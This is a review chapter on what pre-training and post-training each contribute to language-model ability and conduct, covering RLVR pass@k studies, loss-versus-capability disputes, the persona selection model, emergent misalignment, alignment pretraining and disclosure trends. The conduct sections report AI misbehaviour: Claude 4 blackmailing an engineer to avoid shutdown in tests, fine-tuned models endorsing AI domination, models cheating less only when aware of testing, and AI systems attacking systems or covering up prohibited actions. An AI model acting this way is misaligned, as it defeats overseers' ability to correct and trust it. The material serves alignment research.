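In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to models trained with RLVR. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained on checked answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose while pass@256 fell.

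To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest mathematics problems. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They also checked how probable the trained models' answers were under the base model, and found that it was already likely to write them. However, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, produced a model that could solve problems its own base model could not.

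The narrowing more likely comes from how training proceeds than from the KL-penalized objective, since the formula for the best model under a KL penalty implies that any correct answer the reference model sometimes gives should become more common. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and the algorithm samples 16 answers to it, 72% of such groups contain no correct answer and give GRPO no information about correctness. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can make the approach needed for the hard one rarer. A fall in the success rate from 2% to 0.1% would be hard to notice on one attempt but would cut pass@256 from 99.4% to about 23%.

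If this explanation is right, the result reflects the training runs done by early 2025, and a better run might avoid it. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried such a run, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and precise instructions. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with a newer version. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. Where it was already good, pass@k improved little and sometimes fell.

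However, ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on R1's demonstrations, not from a base model. The experiment therefore shows that long reinforcement learning can extend what a distilled model does, but not whether the original Qwen model could have solved the same problems. A model can also fail an unfamiliar puzzle hundreds of times because it misreads the required format, so some of the apparent gains in ability may have come from correcting small mistakes like this.

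### Models trained from scratch

Both studies started from models whose pre-training data other companies had chosen, so nobody outside those companies knows how many similar problems the data contained. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided this by training more than 100 models of their own, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. In each main run, they trained a model first on educational web text and then on mathematical text. Next, they fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked problems and trained it with PPO on other problems from the same sources, rewarding only correct final answers.

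Qi and colleagues varied how many times the model went through the reinforcement learning problems. Its accuracy on a single answer peaked after roughly 8 to 16 passes. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell sharply after the fourth pass, but on the problems it did solve, the share of correct attempts kept rising. The model was therefore becoming more reliable on a shrinking set of problems. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more confident in answers it could already give.

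Their comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning is less one-sided. These are the percentages of mathematics problems solved by models pre-trained on 160 billion tokens, with the score after SFT first and the score after reinforcement learning second:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 16 | Any of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | 12.8 → 17.5 | 14.2 → 22.5 | 34.5 → 45.1 |
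| 4 billion parameters | 22.0 → 27.8 | 26.4 → 34.8 | 47.6 → 58.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 by more than 10 points for both models. The larger model also went from 57.3% to 66.2% on tests of code, logic, tables and common sense, although its reinforcement learning had used only mathematics. These gains do not prove that the models learned to solve new kinds of problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just succeeds rarely. For example, if training raises the chance of success on each attempt at a problem from 2% to 5%, pass@16 doubles from 28% to 56%, even though pass@256 was already close to 100% before training.

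The earlier stages had a large effect on what post-training could achieve. After the same SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of a set of grade-school problems without extra training on mathematical text, and 21.0% with additional training on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of the original web text. Reinforcement learning sometimes did worse than SFT alone when the model had no extra mathematical training, but the gain from it grew as the amount of mathematical text increased. Qi and colleagues call this additional training continued pre-training, which is close to what other developers call mid-training.

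Additional general pre-training helped only up to a limit. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the majority-vote score in mathematics after SFT rose from 8% to 15% as pre-training grew from 20 to 80 billion tokens, but reached only 17% at 320 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but they levelled off at about the same amount of pre-training. The limit was higher for a larger model. With 160 billion tokens of pre-training, the 4-billion-parameter model did better after SFT alone than the smaller one did after reinforcement learning, on all three measures in the table. With less pre-training than that, the larger model had no advantage.

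Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) controlled the data even more tightly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated artificial reasoning problems from basic operations, so they knew which combinations a model had been trained on and could make later problems longer or put them in a new setting. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but not out of reach. It could carry a method over to a new setting if pre-training had included at least a little material from that setting. With the same total computation, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

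This largely reconciles the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of ProRL. More training can only make success more consistent on problems the model already solves fairly often, and it provides no reward to learn from on problems the model never solves. Between these extremes, reinforcement learning can combine known operations into longer solutions that the model hardly ever produced before. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since every operation came from pre-training, but it is more than choosing a format.

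### Equal loss, unequal scores

These experiments tested small models, mostly on mathematics. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the strongest models because their developers do not release the base versions. But since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published how well their base models predict text.

On code from OpenAI's own repository, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. If these are averages per token, uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. Pachocki treats progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes that companies use log-perplexity to agree on common limits. Companies can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is a practical advantage.

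Anthropic's chief science officer answered two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan uses OpenAI's own models to show how much that leaves out. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

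| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so an Anthropic figure of 0.279 does not mean better prediction than an OpenAI figure of 0.904. Within OpenAI, the score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and within Anthropic it rose 10.5 points over three versions of Claude Sonnet with no change. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes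 that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

Part of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 comes from extra computation when the model answers. GPT-4o usually starts its answer at once, while o1 and o3 first write a long chain of reasoning. The index compares finished systems without controlling for the length of their answers. The effect of extra computation is also hard to separate from that of training, because a base model can produce thousands of extra tokens but will rarely use them to check its work without further training.

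GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence against pre-training than it first appears. It had a better base than o3 but never went through the same reinforcement learning for reasoning, so its score reflects a good base with only modest post-training. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which had a worse base and also did no long reasoning. OpenAI could have post-trained GPT-4.5 further. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken a lot of testing, computing power and carefully made data, which are all harder to supply for a large new model, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

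The scores also don't refute Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness what pre-training built, because they measure how often a finished model succeeds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of o3's successes GPT-4o's base model would have reached in 256 attempts. If it would have reached nearly all of them, a 22-point gain would be consistent with post-training only bringing out existing ability. The figures show only that two models with the same base loss can differ enormously in what people can get from them.

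Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. First, a developer can make loss look worse without making the final product worse, for example by changing how the training steps shrink near the end of pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. Second, Kaplan expects a limit to push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's misalignment scores suggest may be less safe.

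Yet Kaplan argues that loss is still a far better guide to what a model can do than training computation is, because better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. So even the main critic of the proposal treats the quality of the base model as one of the better single indicators.

### The acceleration of 2026

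OpenAI's curve covers 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, getting from o3's loss to that of GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years. With so few models, it is uncertain how much the rate increased, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times.

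The flat part of the loss curve covers the years when reasoning models appeared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-5.5, which is on the steep part of the curve, is far more capable than GPT-4.5 from a year earlier, though its loss is about the same.

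If loss determined ability, ability should also have improved about seven times as fast in 2026. METR found no comparable change in the capability index. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders on the public version of the index, the best score rose 7.6 points from June to December 2025 and 7.4 points from December 2025 to June 2026, even though the second period includes four months of the faster fall in loss. Anthropic's version uses a different scale, so its scores can't be added to this series. Post-training may have added less in those months, with better base models making up the difference. Or the gains in prediction may take time to reach finished products, because each new base model needs its own post-training.

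The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for first considering the obvious explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI released a backlog of improvements and then did larger training runs with computing power it had already built up. The steep trend would then reflect catching up, and should not be extended into 2027. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does not claim it is certain.

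Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2024), looks at ability instead of loss in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that continued into late 2026. nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores made a similar jump only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later jump to AI agents helping with AI research, but agents in 2024 were too weak to explain the earlier one. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's jump simply came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after OpenAI's.

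The timing fits OpenAI well, because its scores began rising faster while its loss stayed flat. The fit is less clear for Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, and Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026. Its capability score rose by roughly 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, when loss stayed flat, and by 23 points a year from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, when loss fell. Better base models or more reinforcement learning may explain the faster rise.

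### Can one set of code carry the argument?

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code because a model can score well on text it saw in training by remembering it. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff as saying that this code, which they know is not on the internet, is the best held-out text they have found. The staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code.

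The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set could move individual points, but it is harder to see how it would produce a long run of nearly level results and then a steady fall, unless newer models had something special in common with that code.

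Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. For example, if a model's total prediction error on a passage is 200, its loss per token is 0.80 when the passage is split into 250 tokens and 0.91 when it is split into 220, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it did not, the curve understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and somewhat exaggerates the contrast with 2026. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would not be affected, because all three use the same tokenizer.

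### Ability at a fixed loss

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a test without these problems. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, for which both the base model and an ECI score were available. He measured how well each base model predicted web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of this form:

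ECI score = a − b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date in years)

The constant c, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at a fixed loss was about 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

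The result hardly depended on the choice of text, because loss on code, web text and the mixed collection rose and fell together across models. This weakens Ord's first objection, at least for open models, but does not show that OpenAI's particular set of code is large enough.

The date in the formula stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the base model's loss, so the 52% is not the share of ability that comes from post-training. The date covers better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. It also covers mid-training on synthetic reasoning, if such data helps more with hard problems than with predicting news articles or old code. But every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the regression leaves out the step from ordinary chat models to the first reasoning models, where OpenAI gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1.

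An additive formula also treats the two contributions as separate, but the controlled experiments suggest they may not be. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning achieved more when the model had been pre-trained on more mathematics. A lower loss and better post-training may therefore each increase the benefit of the other. Nineteen models that differ in size, maker and date are too few to estimate this interaction well.

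Ivanov cautiously concludes that if the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would put their money and staff into post-training and longer reasoning, and no model in the sample came from a company in that position.

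## 2023 to 2026: how far post-training can change the character that pre-training leaves

The question of what each stage supplies applies to conduct as well as ability. Two models may be equally able to write a blackmail letter, but only one writes it when the letter would help with its task. Developers rely on post-training to prevent such blackmail, but the base model has already learned to write like honest clerks, con artists and murderous robots, because all of them appear in its training text.

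### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of an idea that several writers had proposed before. To predict how a story or a forum argument continues, a base model needs some representation of what each person in it believes and wants. Pre-training therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training selects one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant, and refines its traits. Anthropic's 2021 prompt of 14 sample conversations had a similar effect, but only while it stayed in the model's input.

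Some habits of finished assistants are hard to explain unless they come from pre-training. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

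Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks, in patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm, secrecy and flattery. Each pattern appears when a model processes text in which people show the trait, and artificially adding it makes the assistant's answers show the trait too. Another pattern separates assistant-like characters from the rest. It already exists in base models, where it seems to mark helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may find patterns left over from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence overstate the role of pre-training.

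If post-training narrows a model to one character, the model should get worse at imitating people in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The base models improved over successive generations of Qwen, and their lead over the post-trained versions grew.

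### What a training example implies

The persona account also predicts how training on one kind of task will affect others. For a prompt x and a response y in the training data, it asks what sort of character would reply to x with y. Training on the pair should then make the Assistant more like that character everywhere, including on unrelated prompts. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley had already applied to RLHF:

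P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Here c is a character, P(c) is its weight before the example, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character would give the response.

Suppose a careful programmer starts with 99 times as much weight as a malicious one. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in 5% of answers to some request, and the malicious one in 50%. Each training example with a hole multiplies the odds of malice by 10. After two examples the odds of malice are 100 to 99, and after three the malicious character has about 91% of the weight. But if the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both programmers would have supplied it, so the examples would not change the odds.

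### From bad code to bad conduct

Betley and colleagues had already run an experiment much like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took models that had been through post-training and fine-tuned them on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. Then they asked the models about other subjects. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. (Misalignment here means conduct that goes against what a model's developers intend, especially harmful conduct.)

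According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

The educational examples are the more informative control because they also teach the model to write insecure code, so neither the code nor further training alone can explain the change. The difference lies in what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. Developers now use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting. When training data contains behaviour they do not want to spread, they rewrite the prompts so that the user asks for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, where the child learns to act rather than to bully.

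The same reasoning applies to harmless training data. Someone who uses archaic names for birds probably lived when those names were common, and a model trained on them stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied the internal activity of versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. One pattern of activity controlled much of the bad behaviour, so that strengthening it produced more misaligned answers and suppressing it produced fewer. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the model towards a kind of character it already contained.

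The account predicts the direction of such effects much better than their size. A careless or sarcastic programmer would also write flawed code, so training should give those characters more weight too. That may be why most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers remained harmless, but the account gives no way to calculate the 20% in advance.

### Where the character may not be the whole story

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user announces a coin toss that will decide whether the assistant solves a problem about dice (heads) or writes a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave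 the two results about equal probability.

The user was speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the coin. Post-training had evidently changed how the model predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. This could be a harmless side effect of training one network for everything. It could also mean that the model pursues some aims without simulating a character who has them, in which case studying the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict the model's behavior.

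More reinforcement learning might make that more likely. Game-playing programs have learned to pursue goals from random starting parameters, with no human characters to draw on. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful, though they did not measure this.

### Changing the text instead

If a model's characters come from its pre-training text, developers can try to improve the text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this with models of 124 million parameters in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated passages for faults such as toxic language, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each passage. The model learned from all the text, but in use it always started from the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted output by up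 to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in mid-training. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they filtered out discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, about 9% of the pre-training data. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations, with explanations of their actions. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

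The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation to an AI assistant and offers two actions, one of them harmful but useful for many possible goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503. These are the percentages of harmful choices by the base models:

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
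| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AIs acting well | 9 | 6 |

Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50%. The ordinary model's 45% may reflect uncertainty more than bad character, and the rise to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models worse. The fall to 9% is too large to be explained by guessing, and the 6% on the other questions shows that the model had not just memorised the right choice for each situation. Filtering helped less, perhaps because the filtered model's training data contained hardly any dilemmas of this kind.

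Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models the same way, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. They tested the models again on the questions with matching documents, now with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, so about two thirds of the effect remained, although the added instruction makes the comparison inexact.

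The model trained with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. This may be because a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. But bad examples did lasting harm when the researchers added them late in training.

Good examples also worked when they came late. One model was given them only in the final billion tokens before post-training, and afterwards chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many throughout pre-training. A company could therefore try the method on a base model it already has. The method did lower the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

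Post-training might have erased more of the gap if it had targeted the problems being tested, which were deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Its safety examples mostly concerned users with harmful requests, and it included no reinforcement learning. The good examples also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

Other studies disagree about how well such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one study in which the effects tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason, and another in which they weakened under active pressure. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts much earlier, adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pre-training documents. It argues that post-training comes too late to give the assistant a robust character, and that later training can erode what post-training adds.

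### Teaching the reasons

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in post-training. Most of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of chats, whereas the tests had it work alone with software tools. The researchers argue that in situations post-training does not cover, a model behaves as pre-training text has led it to expect an AI to behave, and that much of the text behind this expectation is science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so part of its good conduct may have been tied to the name.

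The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant never takes the harmful option, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction to take ethics and openness seriously, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers more often explained why the harmful option was wrong. In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

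The misalignment rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

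Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. This result depended on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. The constitution had grown since 2022 from a list of principles into a long statement of how Claude should act and why.

Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. It reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a broader audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had used this method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

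Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations of AIs directly. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed by ordinary chat data. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats with the same information. The team suspects that training an assistant to answer questions about unfamiliar facts also teaches it to make things up, the effect Schulman had warned about in demonstrations.

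The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas such effects faded in the other study. The difference in training may explain this. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encourage, while training for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers. Companies do both kinds of training, but far more of the training for reasoning.

Lindsey gave a more sober assessment from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads the company's work on the inner workings of models and is also an author of the persona account, mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

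The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that a few kinds of data transfer well and many do not, and they measured the transfer mainly in fictional dilemmas. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so training had taught the model more about the character than the model had adopted.

### Whether a stronger base model behaves better

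Better pre-training might itself make alignment training transfer more widely. Kaplan compares four Claude models that entered post-training together. An automated audit gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, and lower is better. 机器之心 lists the scores, here from the weakest base model to the strongest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
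| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable base model more easily draws the right general lesson from alignment training. But Anthropic uses thousands of separate training tasks, and if the reward for even one is badly designed, heavy reinforcement learning can amplify misbehaviour and teach the model to chase scores. Some recently reported incidents involved such faulty tasks. This is why Kaplan worries that a cap on loss could make models less safe.

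Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better only while the test lasts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

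A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with an incentive to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single task. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which could mean that its behaviour had improved or that it sometimes recognised the test unaided.

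Stronger base models may also be harder to supervise. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to check. Lindsey reports the same about Mythos 5.2. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too, and still considers unlimited reinforcement learning on a capped base model the greater risk.

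## 2023 to 2026: why the leading recipes are less public than the older ones

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models, because the company has released neither their base models nor a full account of how it trained them. OpenAI discloses similarly little about its models. In 2022, however, both companies published how much data they used to train their assistants and many of the settings.

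### What a developer can publish

A developer can disclose only the names of its methods, such as SFT followed by PPO. It can also give the amounts of data and the settings, such as the size of the KL penalty, which lets another team try something similar. To repeat the training, that team also needs the demonstrations and comparisons, and preferably the training code. The developer can separately release the weights (the trained parameters) of the finished model and of the base model. Having the base model lets researchers measure what post-training changed.

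In this table, the columns from "Method" to "Code" refer to post-training:

| Model | Method | Amounts | Settings | Data | Code | Final weights | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Outline | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Meta's |
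| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not in full | No | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Outline | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Outline | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The older papers also left things out. OpenAI reported InstructGPT's KL penalty to two decimal places but did not release the customers' prompts, the labellers' rankings or the model itself. Meta released Llama 2's weights and reported exactly how many comparisons it had collected, but did not release the comparisons. Only Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute, come with everything needed to repeat the post-training. Olmo 3 also comes with its pre-training data, whereas Tülu 3 starts from a Llama model whose training text Meta has not released.

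The leading companies never gave outsiders enough information to rebuild their assistants. They have now also stopped publishing the amounts and settings that let readers see how much each stage contributed.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes the model's training in one short paragraph. GPT-4 is a Transformer that was trained to predict tokens in public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

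OpenAI was selective even where the report is technical. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from much smaller models, using a formula of this form:

L(C) = a · Cᵇ + c

C is the amount of training computation, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much was used. The prediction was accurate, although the smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But the chart gives computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so it shows the shape of the curve but not how much computation GPT-4 took.

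OpenAI also reported that GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. It concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. This is plausible, since multiple-choice questions leave little room for post-training to improve the form of an answer, but OpenAI never released the base model for others to test. OpenAI had put some of GSM8K's training problems into GPT-4's pre-training data. In a comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, whatever the model learned from those worked examples would count as a gain from pre-training, although other developers often save such examples for post-training.

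According to Lambert, the term "post-training" itself came from OpenAI and first became prominent through this report.

### A falling score for transparency

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. A company earns one point for each kind of information it discloses, up to 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

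| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop from 58 to 41 probably overstates the change. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several of the others stricter, and the list of companies changed. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a new procedure in which companies wrote their own reports and could include previously unpublished information.

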